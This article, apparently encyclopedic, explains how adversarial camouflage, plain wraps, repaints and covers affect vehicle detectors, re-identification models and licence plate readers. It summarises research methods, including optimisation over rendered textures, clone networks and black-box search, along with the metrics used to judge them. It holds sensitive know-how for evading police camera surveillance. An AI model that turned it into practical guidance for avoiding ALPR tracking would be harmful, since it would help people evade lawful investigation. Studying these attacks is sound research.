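# Adversarial camouflage and physical concealment against vehicle detection and re-identification

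## How cameras find and match a car, and what it means to hide from them

Adversarial camouflage is a pattern that covers most of a vehicle's body and causes a neural network to make errors about the vehicle. A designer computes the pattern, then prints it on a wrap or paints it on. It can target vehicle detectors or vehicle re-identification (re-ID) models. A detector draws a box around each vehicle in an image and assigns the vehicle a class and a confidence score. A re-ID model uses appearance, not the number plate, to determine whether images from different cameras show the same vehicle. Researchers have worked on such patterns since 2018, first on simulated cars and later on full-size ones, and extended the work to police cameras in 2026.

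Researchers do not yet know how much of the effect remains on real cars and against software the designer had no access to. Results are hard to compare, partly because "hidden" can mean several things. For example, a camera may well read the plate of a car that a detector misses.

### One car, two cameras

A silver hatchback passes camera A at nine o'clock and camera B ten minutes later. Both cameras are automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), roadside or vehicle-mounted systems that read plates and often also record the vehicle's appearance.

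A license plate camera needs a trigger to take a picture. The *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), lists the usual triggers for fixed cameras: infrared beams, induction loops in the road, and laser range sensors. Most cameras on patrol cars instead use software that searches the video, which can run at up to 60 images a second, for anything that looks like a plate. None of these methods needs an image-based vehicle detector, so a body pattern that defeats such a detector won't necessarily stop the camera from taking a picture.

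Camera systems often take two pictures, an infrared one of the plate and a colour one of the whole vehicle. The infrared camera usually has a filter that blocks visible light. The colour camera needs white light, so it is of little use at night without a lamp. A pattern designed in visible colours therefore affects the colour picture, but its effect on the infrared picture depends on how the inks reflect infrared light.

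Where the system records appearance, a detector can find the hatchback in the colour picture, and other software then identifies what the detector found. Flock, an American ALPR company, lists make, colour, body type and "distinguishing characteristics" among the details its software may extract, in Lieberman (2026), *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*. To read the plate, software locates it, separates the characters from the background and converts them to text, a step that can misread a B as an 8. The system stores the text in a database with the time, place and pictures, and may compare it with a list of wanted vehicles.

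Ten minutes later camera B makes its own record. If both cameras read the plate, linking the two records is a text search. Otherwise, the link has to come from appearance. The re-ID model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar vehicles lie close together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep-Learning-based Vehicle Re-Identification* (Amiri, Kaya and Keçeli, 2024) describes a common way to train this placement, which penalizes the model for putting two images of the same car far apart or images of different cars too close together. The embedding can be long. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,608 numbers per image. Software then measures the distance from camera B's embedding (the query) to every stored one (the gallery) and returns a ranked list, nearest first.

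Two silver hatchbacks of the same model make this hard, since the only differences may be a sticker behind the windscreen or a dent.

### The confidence threshold

A detector outputs six values for each vehicle: four coordinates for the box, a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (*Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation*, 2022). The system discards any detection that scores below the confidence threshold.

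Suppose the detector returns two boxes for camera A's picture, one around the hatchback with a score of 0.88 and one around a shadow with a score of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps the car and drops the shadow. If the owner then wraps the car and its score falls to 0.41, whether the wrap hides the car depends on the threshold. The system drops the car at 0.5 but still records it at 0.35. An operator who lowers the threshold to 0.2 also keeps the car, but gets the shadow and every other false box that scores above 0.2.

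The choice of threshold can change published results considerably. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, digitally added computed patches to pictures of people. Against the detector YOLO26s, the patches succeeded 40.7% of the time with the threshold at 0.1 and 67.9% with it at 0.7. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, ran a small test on scale-model vehicles. They set their thresholds at 0.948 and 0.806, where the detectors best balanced false boxes against missed vehicles. A camouflaged vehicle with a score as high as 0.71 therefore counted as not detected, and the attack success rate was 100%. At 0.5, which Liang and colleagues treat as the conventional setting for detectors with a fixed list of classes, that vehicle would have counted as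 detected.

### Measures for detectors

Scoring a detector starts with deciding whether a predicted box is in the right place. The usual test is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are the same size and 200 pixels wide, and the predicted one is 50 pixels to the side, the ratio is 0.6. At 80 pixels it drops to 0.43.

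To calculate average precision, researchers lower the confidence threshold in steps and record precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of vehicles present that the detector finds. They then average precision over all levels of recall (101 in the widely used COCO scheme, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes). AP50 is this average when a box counts as correct at an overlap ratio of one half or more.

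AP50 is the most common metric in work on vehicle camouflage, but it is easy to read too much into it. It depends on the order of the detection scores and ignores their size. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out this weakness and adds that average precision gives no guidance on which threshold to use. If a pattern halves every car's score but all false boxes still score lower than the cars, the order and AP50 stay the same, yet a camera with a threshold of 0.5 now misses every car. A pattern can also cut AP50 sharply while leaving most cars above the threshold of a system that tolerates false boxes.

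The miss rate is the share of vehicles present that the detector fails to report at one stated threshold. It is closer to what an operator would notice, but it includes cars the detector would have missed anyway.

Attack success rate is the share of test images in which the pattern has the intended effect, as each study defines it. It is meant to isolate the pattern's own contribution. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines success as the camouflaged vehicle's confidence score falling below 50%. Liang and colleagues use a stricter test. They first cover the patch's spot with a plain grey square and keep only the images in which the model still finds its target. They then count how many of those images make the model miss its target when the computed patch replaces the square.

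Suppose a detector finds a car in 95 of 100 pictures when the car is bare, 90 when it has a plain grey cover, and 60 when it has the adversarial pattern, with each smaller group lying inside the larger one. The miss rate with the pattern is 40%. The attack success rate is 35 out of 95, or 37%, against the bare car, and 30 out of 90, or 33%, against the grey cover. The gap between the two success rates is small here, but it grows when the plain cover alone causes many of the misses. For vehicles, the fair comparison is with an ordinary repaint or a plain wrap.

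### Measures for matching

Re-ID has two standard figures. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top image in the ranked list shows the right car. Mean average precision (mAP) takes in the whole list. For one query $q$,

$$AP_q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{g} P_i \, r_i$$

where $g$ is the number of images in the gallery, $M$ is how many of them show the query car, $P_i$ is the share of correct images among the top $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the image at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The mAP is the mean of $AP_q$ over all queries. If three gallery images show the hatchback and they land at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and $AP_q$ is 0.72. Rank-1 counts the same query as a full success. (Detection papers also use "mAP", for average precision averaged over object classes. The two are different quantities.)

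On VeRi-776, a standard collection of 49,357 surveillance images of 776 vehicles, Li and colleagues reach 98.3% rank-1 and 87.8% mAP. These scores overstate how well re-ID works on unfamiliar vehicles. In *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification*, Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues (2026) found that at least 90% of the vehicles in the test set match a training vehicle in type, model and colour. When they retrained three leading models without certain vehicle types, including hatchbacks, and tested them on those types, the mAP of one model, TransReID, fell from 90.4% on familiar types to 57.2%. It fell to 46.6% when the model had only front views to match against rear views. A matcher may therefore fail on an unusual car that has no adversarial pattern, so re-ID experiments need to compare the patterned car with an unpatterned one of the same type.

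A system can also reject a highly ranked image as a match. *Object Re-identification via Spatial-temporal Fusion Networks and Causal Identity Matching* (2024), which imitates real surveillance, accepts only the top image, and only if its similarity to the query exceeds 0.6. This cut-off serves the same purpose as the confidence threshold in detection.

### Four outcomes

People use "invisible to cameras" for any of the following.

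| Outcome | What the camera network still holds | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not detected | The video, and perhaps the plate | Miss rate, AP50 |
| The car is detected as something else | A box with the wrong class, make or colour | Attack success rate, if the study counts wrong names |
| The car is detected but not matched | A sound record at each camera, with no link between them | Rank-1 accuracy, re-ID mAP |
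| Only the plate is missing | Picture, make, colour, time and place | Plate-reading accuracy |

Most results don't clearly separate the top two rows. Researchers usually compute average precision class by class, so a hatchback that the detector boxes correctly but labels "boat" counts as a missed car. Someone searching the records for cars would not find it, but the box and the picture still exist. Liang and colleagues did separate cases with no box from cases with a misplaced box. Their patches made one detector, YOLO11s, fail on 78.3% of the images, and in 72.8% it drew no box.

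Ordinary concealment can also lead to misclassification. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses close-up photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers. The vehicles are still easy to see, but the covers hide the details that distinguish one type from another.

A subtler way for a car to hide is to avoid being matched between cameras, but a loud pattern may make matching easier. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues note that matching two pictures from the same side relies on details such as stickers, scratches and logos. A one-off wrap is in effect a very large sticker, so even if it pushes a car below a detector's threshold on one camera, it could make the car easier to recognize on the next. Methods designed to defeat re-ID have to account for this.

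In all four cases, a person watching the video may still see the car and recognise it. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested 25 people and several general-purpose AI models on pictures from a forward-facing and a rear-facing camera on a moving vehicle. They had to match a car filmed by the forward camera to one of at least three candidates in a later picture from the rear camera. The people were right in 92% to 94% of trials and the best model in 76.6%. The cars had no camouflage and the models had no special training in re-ID, so the results don't directly show how wraps affect people or software. But they do make it unsafe to assume that an investigator with the footage would fail to recognise a car just because software did.

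### Adversarial examples, patches and full-body patterns

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out the textbook form, in which the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ and looks for the $\delta$ that moves the output furthest while remaining too small for a person to notice.

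That form is of little use on a road. Cameras don't reliably capture faint changes, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that distance, angle and lighting distort what a camera does capture. Physical patterns are therefore usually large and obvious. An adversarial patch confines the computed pattern to one small, usually flat area, such as a door or a bonnet. It is cheap to print, but a camera on the other side of the car can't see it. Adversarial camouflage covers most of the body and can work from all sides, but the designer has to account for curved panels, and some parts stay bare. In simulated tests, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that patterns worked less well from low camera angles, where the visible tyres gave the detector a strong cue. A camera on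 the roof of a patrol car has a similarly low view.

How much the designer knows about the model matters as much as the area covered. In a white-box setting, the designer can see inside the model and compute exactly how each colour change would affect the score. In a black-box setting, the designer has at most the model's outputs. A commercial ALPR is a black box to nearly everyone outside the company that makes it, so a pattern meant for one is usually designed on another model and depends on transfer, which is a pattern's success against a model it was not designed on.

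### The design problem as a formula

Most adversarial camouflage solves some version of this problem:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{V}}\Big[\, s\big(R(T, v)\big) \Big]$$

$T$ is a texture, meaning a colour for every point on the car's paintable surface, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of textures that a printer can produce. $v$ is one combination of viewing direction, distance and lighting, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the range of these conditions the designer expects, with a probability for each. $R$ is a renderer, software that draws the car with texture $T$ under conditions $v$, and $s$ is the detector's confidence score for the car in the rendered image. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over conditions drawn at random from $\mathcal{V}$, and $\arg\min$ gives the texture with the lowest average, $T^{*}$.

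The designer samples a batch of random conditions, renders the car under each, runs the detector, and calculates how a small change at each point of the texture would change the average score. That calculation needs a differentiable renderer, which can compute how each change in the surface would change the picture. The designer then adjusts the texture slightly to lower the score and repeats with new conditions.

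The averaging idea is called expectation over transformation and comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their goal was slightly different: they wanted an image classifier to give an object one particular wrong label, and they added a penalty for visible change. They noted that, for a fixed pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, which makes the calculation simple. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso was labelled espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The objects were small, and the textures were tested on the same classifier used to design them.

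The formula also shows where a pattern can fail. The score $s$ comes from the designer's model, and the police may run a different one. $\mathcal{V}$ is the designer's guess at real conditions, so the calculation doesn't protect against rain or glare left out of it. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger pattern. Finally, the calculation lowers only the average score, while a camera that films continuously gets many chances to catch the same car. If a pattern hid the car in 90% of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden through ten of them would be about 35%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a success rate per image still overstates how often a car gets past a camera unrecorded.

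## Before adversarial patterns: repainting, wraps and covers

Owners can change how a car looks without a computed pattern. They can have it repainted or have its panels covered in single-colour vinyl film (a plain wrap). They can also add or remove stickers and roof racks, cover the car when it is parked, or let dirt build up. These ordinary changes are the baseline for computed patterns, which also alter the car's colour.

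| Change | Steps it could affect | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint or plain wrap | Colour label, re-ID between the old and new look | Plate, shape, lights, wheels, glass |
| Decals added or removed | Re-ID, mainly between pictures of the side that carries them | Plate, main colour, shape |
| Roof rack or load | Re-ID, perhaps the body-type label | Plate, colour |
| Cover on a parked car | Plate reading, colour label, re-ID, perhaps detection | Location, rough size and outline |
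| Dirt | Colour label, small identifying marks, sometimes plate reading | Shape |

A plain colour change probably has little effect on detection, since detectors learn from cars of many colours, though low contrast might matter in some scenes. *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future* (2021) lists cars that match their background and loads that change a vehicle's outline between sightings as known problems for re-ID. Amiri and colleagues also say that adding or removing accessories makes matching harder.

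A cover hides more than any other item in the table, but only while the car is parked. Patrol-car cameras that search video for plates may not take a picture of a covered car. Once the cover is removed or dirt is washed off, the car looks as it did before and matches its earlier images again. A repaint or wrap matters most for matching because it lasts.

### How far matching depends on colour

Designers of re-ID models have often assumed that a car's colour never changes. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute-guided Feature Learning Network for Vehicle Re-identification*, state that two images with different colours can't show the same vehicle. One branch of their network learns to recognise colour and type, and guides a second branch, which learns identity, towards the relevant parts of the picture. On VeRi-776, features from the colour-and-type branch alone ranked the right car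 first for 80.2% of queries, compared with 89.7% for the identity branch and 90.9% for the two together. In plots of the embeddings, different cars of the same colour or type tended to cluster together. If a car changed colour, its new embedding would therefore probably be further from those of its earlier pictures.

The 80.2% doesn't measure colour alone, because the branch also learns vehicle type and may pick up other details. *Attributes Guided Feature Learning for Vehicle Re-identification* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tests the effect of adding branches one at a time. With branches for camera view and vehicle type, the network reached 60.5% mAP on VeRi-776. Adding a colour branch raised that to 61.1%, while rank-1 accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.4%. On VehicleID, a collection of about 26,000 vehicles, the colour branch added two points of mAP in a test with 800 cars. The network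 could still rely heavily on colour despite these small gains, because it had colour pictures as input from the start and the extra branch could add only what the rest of the network had missed.

Some matching errors suggest that shape can outweigh colour. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, an ordinary network ranked two similarly shaped cars of other colours highest. In another, the query was a white car, and the network put grey cars at ranks 2 to 4. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, which don't show how common such errors are. Still, a model that makes these errors may also match a car after its colour changes, particularly if the change is slight.

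Researchers could measure the dependence on colour directly by converting every picture to greyscale and seeing how far mAP falls, or by recolouring only the car's body in the query picture and seeing how far the correct matches drop down the list. Published tests of either kind on vehicles are hard to find, and there appears to be no controlled test of a real car filmed before and after a repaint or wrap.

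The recolouring experiment looks feasible. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (Orrú, Foggiatto et al., 2026) used an AI image editor to change the colour of vehicle bodies in surveillance photographs while keeping the pose and background. Two people checked each of the 14,040 results and together accepted 6,028. The paper used the accepted images to train colour-recognition software, but similar images could test a re-ID model.

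The nearest available measurement comes from matching colour pictures to near-infrared ones, which have no ordinary colour. *MDReID* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used RGBNT100, a set of 100 vehicles photographed in colour, near-infrared and thermal infrared at once. Its model reached 85.3% mAP when the query and gallery both had all three kinds of picture, and 45.4% with a colour query and a near-infrared gallery. EDITOR, a model designed for queries and galleries with the same kinds of picture, fell from 82.1% to 2.8%.

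These drops overstate the effect of a wrap. The harder test also removes the thermal images, and paint, glass and lamps all look different in near-infrared, whereas a wrap changes only the panels. The gap between the two models is more informative because it shows that much of the loss depends on whether a model's designers planned for the change. Training on cars that never change colour does not teach a model to ignore colour.

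### Colour labels go wrong anyway

Recognition systems can misidentify the colour of a car that nobody has altered. Orrú and colleagues used 24,945 police-camera images from Paraná, Brazil. Their best system named the colour correctly in 94.6% of test images, but its accuracy was only 79.7% when every colour counted equally, because it did worse on rare ones. Reviewers examined 785 of its errors and judged 58.5% ambiguous even to a person. The system often confused grey and silver. It also labelled some silver cars white, usually in images with highlights or low contrast. *Methods of the Vehicle Re-identification* (2020) gives an example of a car labelled grey that looks nearly white in sunlight.

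Vehicle colour recognition is worse at night. Lima, Laroca and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Enhancing Vehicle Color Recognition in Adverse Conditions*, found that night scenes accounted for a large share of their best model's errors. In the Paraná set, 6,327 images, a quarter of the total, are labelled "unknown" for colour, mostly because they are infrared night pictures or show motorcycles.

How much a wrap disrupts a search therefore depends on how strictly the system uses colour. *PAMTRI* (2020) suggests using predicted attributes such as colour and type to discard unlikely pairs before matching. A system that discards every pair whose colours disagree cannot match a car before and after a colour change, however similar the rest looks. It would also miss some unaltered silver cars that the software labelled white. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance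 Scenarios* (2026) proposes the more careful approach of first judging whether the colour in a picture is clear enough to trust. An operator who knows about these errors might search for silver, grey and white together, which would still find a silver car wrapped in white.

### What survives a change of colour

A wrap covers a car's painted panels but leaves the windscreen, lamps and wheels unchanged, along with most of the details that distinguish two cars of the same make, model and colour. Khorramshahi, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual-Path Model With Adaptive Attention For Vehicle Re-Identification*, give window stickers, wheel rims and the indicator lights on side mirrors as examples of such details. Their model estimates which way the car is facing, then picks seven landmarks that should be visible from that side and extracts extra detail around them. Adding this second path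 to a network that processed the whole car raised mAP on VeRi-776 from 55.8% to 61.2%, and rank-1 from 84.7% to 89.0%. The areas around the landmarks include some paint, so a wrap could remove part of that gain.

*Part-based Multi-stream Model for Vehicle Searching* (2019) uses the lower front of a car to identify its model and decorations behind the windscreen to identify the individual car. *Discriminative-Region Attention and Orthogonal-View Generation Model for Vehicle Re-Identification* (2022) describes software that automatically finds lamps and annual inspection stickers. Damage can also help, and *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) gives the example of two similar white minivans, one with a broken tail light.

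A wrap also leaves a vehicle's make and body type unchanged. *Vehicle Re-identification Method Based on Vehicle Attribute and Mutual Exclusion Between Cameras* (2021), a competition entry, raised the similarity score of any two pictures that appeared to show the same brand or class of vehicle. This adjustment, which doesn't use colour, increased mAP from 65.8% to 68.5%.

All of this works best when both pictures show the same side of the car. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues tested TransReID on unfamiliar body types in VeRI-Wild, a dataset of about 40,000 vehicles. It reached 80.4% mAP when the views matched and 50.2% when they didn't. A front view and a rear view share no stickers or lamps, so matching them depends on general properties such as shape and colour, which makes colour most useful when the views differ.

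### A silver car turns orange

Suppose camera A films the front of a silver hatchback on Monday. On Tuesday the owner has the car wrapped in plain orange. Camera A films the front again on Wednesday, and camera B films the rear on Thursday. Assume for now that neither camera reads the plate.

The new colour makes Monday's and Wednesday's pictures harder to match, though it may still be possible. A search for silver cars misses Wednesday's picture, and the colour change probably pushes the two embeddings apart. But both pictures show the front, so the headlamps, the grille and any windscreen sticker can still match. Monday's and Thursday's pictures are much harder to match, because one shows the front and the other the rear, and the colour they would normally share has changed. They share only the general shape, which is the same for every hatchback of that model.

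The Wednesday and Thursday pictures also show opposite ends of the car, but both ends are orange. The Paraná counts give a rough idea of how much the matching colour helps a search. Among images with a known colour, 3,826 of 18,618 show silver vehicles and 46 show orange ones. In 10,000 pictures with the same mix of colours, a search for silver would return about 2,055 and a search for orange about 25, if the software named every colour correctly. An investigator without the plate would therefore have far fewer pictures to check after the wrap changed the car from silver to orange, and restricting the search to hatchbacks would leave fewer still.

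Licence plate readings can link sightings of the car in silver to sightings of it in orange. One readable plate from Monday and one from either Wednesday or Thursday are enough, because the orange colour already helps to link the two later days.

Data on place and time can help re-identify a car without its plate. When Wang and colleagues added such data to their model, rank-1 accuracy on VeRi-776 rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. *Improving Vehicle Re-Identification using CNN Latent Spaces* (2019) reports that its model could hardly tell apart two cars of the same colour and model by looks alone, and recommends adding the plate or data on place and time. If two sightings are ten minutes apart, a travel-time check can rule out cars that couldn't have made the trip, but between Monday and Wednesday it rules out almost nothing, because a car could have crossed the city many times.

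A habitual route is better evidence over several days. Suppose a silver hatchback passed camera A at about 8:10 every weekday until Monday, and from Wednesday an orange one of the same model passes at that time. The silver car's disappearance and the orange car's arrival suggest that they are the same vehicle. This evidence is circumstantial, since a neighbour might have bought an orange hatchback, and a later picture of the silver car would count against the link.

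### Does a conspicuous wrap make a car easier to follow?

The orange wrap in the example makes the car easier to follow, but only from Wednesday onwards. It also weakens the link back to Monday, so the silver car is harder to find.

The effect also depends on how rare the colour is. If the owner had chosen white, the most common colour in the Paraná set, the search would return about 3,960 pictures in 10,000, nearly twice as many as for silver. A white wrap would also make the car harder to pick out on Thursday. At night, even orange may give little help.

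A recognition system may not flag a partly wrapped car as unusual either. Orrú and colleagues found that their system often labelled multicoloured vehicles as white, commonly when the second colour showed only in a small area.

A rare colour clearly makes a car easier to find for a person or for a search by description such as Flock's. It could plausibly help a re-ID model too, but this has not been measured. Models are trained on ordinary traffic, where such colours are scarce. An unfamiliar colour might cause the same trouble as an unfamiliar body type, or it might give the car an embedding far from all the others and make it very easy to find. Testing this would require filming the same cars with and without the wrap, and scoring matches between wrapped and unwrapped footage separately from matches within the wrapped footage.

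### Registering a colour change

Some vehicle registers also record colour, which gives investigators another way to link a vehicle's old and new looks. In the United Kingdom, the government page *Change vehicle details on a V5C registration certificate (log book)* requires owners to update the certificate with the DVLA, the national licensing agency, when they change a vehicle's colour. In the Cayman Islands, DVDL's *I recently changed the color and or the engine size* requires owners to notify the department of a colour change within 14 days.

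If the owner of the hatchback reports the wrap, the colour registered for its plate changes from silver to orange. If the owner doesn't, anyone who looks up the plate will find the wrong colour. That mismatch is weak evidence of a wrap, because the colour labels in the Paraná set come from official vehicle documents and often disagree with what the camera recorded.

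## 2018 to 2022: adversarial paint is designed in simulators

A plain wrap changes a car's look without targeting any particular network. To target one, a designer has to work out how thousands of different paint changes would alter a detector's score. Repainting a real car that often is impractical, so the first designers worked in simulators, usually CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. CARLA comes with towns and vehicles, and a short program can repaint a car, move the camera and take another picture.

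Game engines draw convincing cars, but they leave out something the designer needs. By the chain rule, the effect of paint on the score is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial T_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial T_j}$$

where $s$ is the detector's score, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the picture, and $T_j$ is the colour at point $j$ of the texture. The first factor is how the score responds to each pixel. A detector is a neural network, so standard software can compute this. The second factor, how each pixel responds to the paint, depends on the renderer, and an ordinary game engine doesn't compute it. The designer can see that a pattern scored 0.8, but not which parts of it to change.

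### Learning to imitate the simulator

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, avoided the problem by training a second neural network, which later papers call a clone network, to imitate the simulator and the detector together. The clone predicts the score the detector would give a simulated car painted with a given pattern. Because the clone is a neural network, the designer can compute how each colour affects the predicted score.

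The method alternates between two steps. In the first, the clone learns from patterns the simulator has applied and the detector's actual scores for them. In the second, the designer adjusts the pattern to lower the clone's predicted score. The next round of training can correct the clone where its predictions were wrong.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes CAMOU as the first physical vehicle camouflage. "Physical" here means that the pattern goes on the car's surface rather than the finished image, although the experiments took place in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues reported that the pattern hid the vehicle in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

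The clone is the weak point, because if it is accurate only for patterns like those it was trained on, the designer may find a pattern that fools the clone but not the real detector. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, had this problem when they tried to rebuild CAMOU. Their clone was accurate only within a small range of colours, and after a few updates it no longer gave useful directions. They had neither the original code nor the implementation details, so the fault may have been in their version. A later group got a rebuilt CAMOU to work, though its pattern was only modestly better than random colours.

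### Searching by trial and error

Wu and colleagues used no gradients and instead tried many patterns, kept the best and varied them. Searching a full texture this way would be hopeless, because in CARLA it is 2,048 pixels square and so has about 12.6 million colour values. They therefore searched for a pattern of 16 by 16 pixels, which has only 768 values, and filled the texture with it. In their best setting, they enlarged each pixel of the pattern to a block 32 pixels wide, which made a tile 512 pixels wide. They covered the texture with 16 copies of this tile, so the car looked covered in a coarse mosaic.

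The search began with 100 random patterns, and the five best became starting points. The program made and tested 20 slightly altered versions of each. If one beat the current pattern, the program moved to it and made the next set of changes in the same direction. Otherwise it tried new random directions. After three steps from every starting point, it made larger random changes to a pool of the 20 best patterns to avoid getting stuck, then chose new starting points. It stopped after five rounds, when gains had become slow.

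In each test, Wu and colleagues painted the car, photographed it from 16 camera positions and averaged the scores from the target detector, Light-Head R-CNN. The search required the detector's scores but no knowledge of its internal workings. For the final evaluation, they used 96 camera positions, with 24 directions at each of four distances up to about 15 metres.

The detector found a black car in 91% of these pictures, a car with random mosaics in 57%, and a car with the searched pattern in 39%. Covering the car in random coloured blocks accounted for 34 points of the 52-point drop, and the search accounted for the other 18. The blocks needed sharp edges to have much effect. When the researchers enlarged random patterns by blending neighbouring colours, the detector still found the car 88% of the time, which they suggested was because blurred patterns look more like ordinary car paint.

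Block size also affected detection. The detector found vehicles painted with the searched pattern in 67% of pictures with blocks 128 pixels wide and no repetition, and in 47% with blocks 16 pixels wide. All of this work was in simulation, and black was the only plain colour tested.

### Working without a 3D car

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) avoided 3D rendering by adding patterns directly to photographs. Its method, UPC, alters the whole photograph to imitate changes in viewpoint and lighting, and alters the pattern to imitate stretching and bending. These operations are simple enough for gradients to pass through. UPC is meant to find one pattern that works on every object in a category. The researchers developed it mainly on people, using 200 photographs.

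The target was Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages. A region proposal network first suggests boxes that might contain something, and a second stage names the contents and corrects the boxes. UPC attacks both stages by minimising

$$L = L_{rpn} + \lambda_1 L_{cls} + \lambda_2 L_{reg} + L_{tv}$$

- $L_{rpn}$ pushes the proposed boxes towards a "background" score and shifts or distorts them.
- $L_{cls}$ lowers the score of the correct name, or raises that of a chosen wrong one.
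- $L_{reg}$ distorts the final boxes.
- $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels.

For the first 100 rounds, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are zero, so the method mainly optimizes the pattern to reduce the number of good proposals. It then adds the attack on the second stage. After each update, it pulls the pattern to within a fixed distance of an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, so that people might mistake it for decoration.

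Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on virtual people in 20 scenes, with 18 cameras and three levels of light, which gave 1,080 images for each arrangement of patterns. For a standing figure wearing eight patterns, the share of correct detections fell from 98% to 7%. Army-style clothing reduced it by only one percentage point, and unaltered natural pictures by two. Computing the pattern was therefore essential on people, whereas random blocks produced much of the effect on Wu and colleagues' car. The effect also depended heavily on the detector. When virtual walking people wore a pattern designed on one version of Faster R-CNN, 4% of detections were correct on that model and 69% on YOLOv3.

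The researchers then put patterns on two real cars, a champagne Volvo XC60 and a white Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres bare. They took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 metres away and within 45 degrees to either side. The detector classified the bare cars correctly every time and the patterned cars correctly in 24% of photographs. In the published examples it often labelled the patterned cars as birds, which means it still drew a box around them. The test had no control car with an ordinary picture or random pattern, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from computing the pattern.

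### How a flat picture gets onto a curved car

UPC's shortcut works for patches seen from a limited range of angles. A pattern that has to work from every side needs a 3D model, and designers began using differentiable renderers in 2021.

A 3D car model is a mesh, a shell made of small flat triangles. Software paints it by texture mapping, which assigns each corner of each triangle a position on a flat image. To colour one pixel of the final picture, the renderer finds the triangle visible there, works out which point of the triangle the pixel shows, looks up the colour at the matching point on the flat image and adjusts it for the light.

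Suppose a pixel on the car door falls between two points of the texture, $A$ and $B$, and is closer to $A$. The renderer might compute it as

$$x = 0.8\,(0.7A + 0.3B)$$

where 0.8 is the effect of the light. Raising $A$ by 10 raises the pixel by 5.6. A differentiable renderer keeps track of these weights. It multiplies each one by the detector's sensitivity to that pixel and adds the results over all the pixels and pictures in which $A$ appears. The sum tells the designer whether to make $A$ lighter or darker.

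Flattening a car's surface into an image always stretches some parts and cuts others along seams. Rendering the car also requires choosing which triangle each pixel shows. A tiny change in the car's shape can switch a pixel abruptly from door to road, so this step has no useful gradient. In 2018, Kato, Ushiku and Harada introduced the neural renderer, which supplies an approximate gradient. A designer who changes only the paint largely avoids the problem because the car's outline stays fixed.

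The neural renderer draws only the car, so the designer has to paste it into a separate street scene. The combined image lacks the interactions between the car and its surroundings, including shadows that fall across the car, reflections and the view through the windscreen.

### Drawing a network's attention off the car

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the neural renderer to target a network's attention maps instead of directly lowering a detector's score. These heat maps show which parts of a picture contribute most to the network's answer. The researchers expected different networks to concentrate on similar parts of a car, so that a pattern that disperses one network's attention should also disturb others. Their numerical check of this was limited to comparing the maps of four image classifiers for a single picture of a panda.

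DAS starts with an ordinary decoration on the car, such as a smiling-face sticker, and adjusts it to minimise

$$L = L_d + \lambda L_e + L_s$$

The attack itself is in the first term:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

The software divides the attention map into $K$ connected hot regions. $G_k$ is the total heat in region $k$, $N_k$ is its size in pixels, and $N$ is the size of the whole map. The term falls when hot regions cool or shrink. $L_e$ penalises departures from the original sticker, and the penalty for a given change is 81 times as large along the sticker's outlines as elsewhere. $L_s$ sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth colour. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the result must resemble the sticker.

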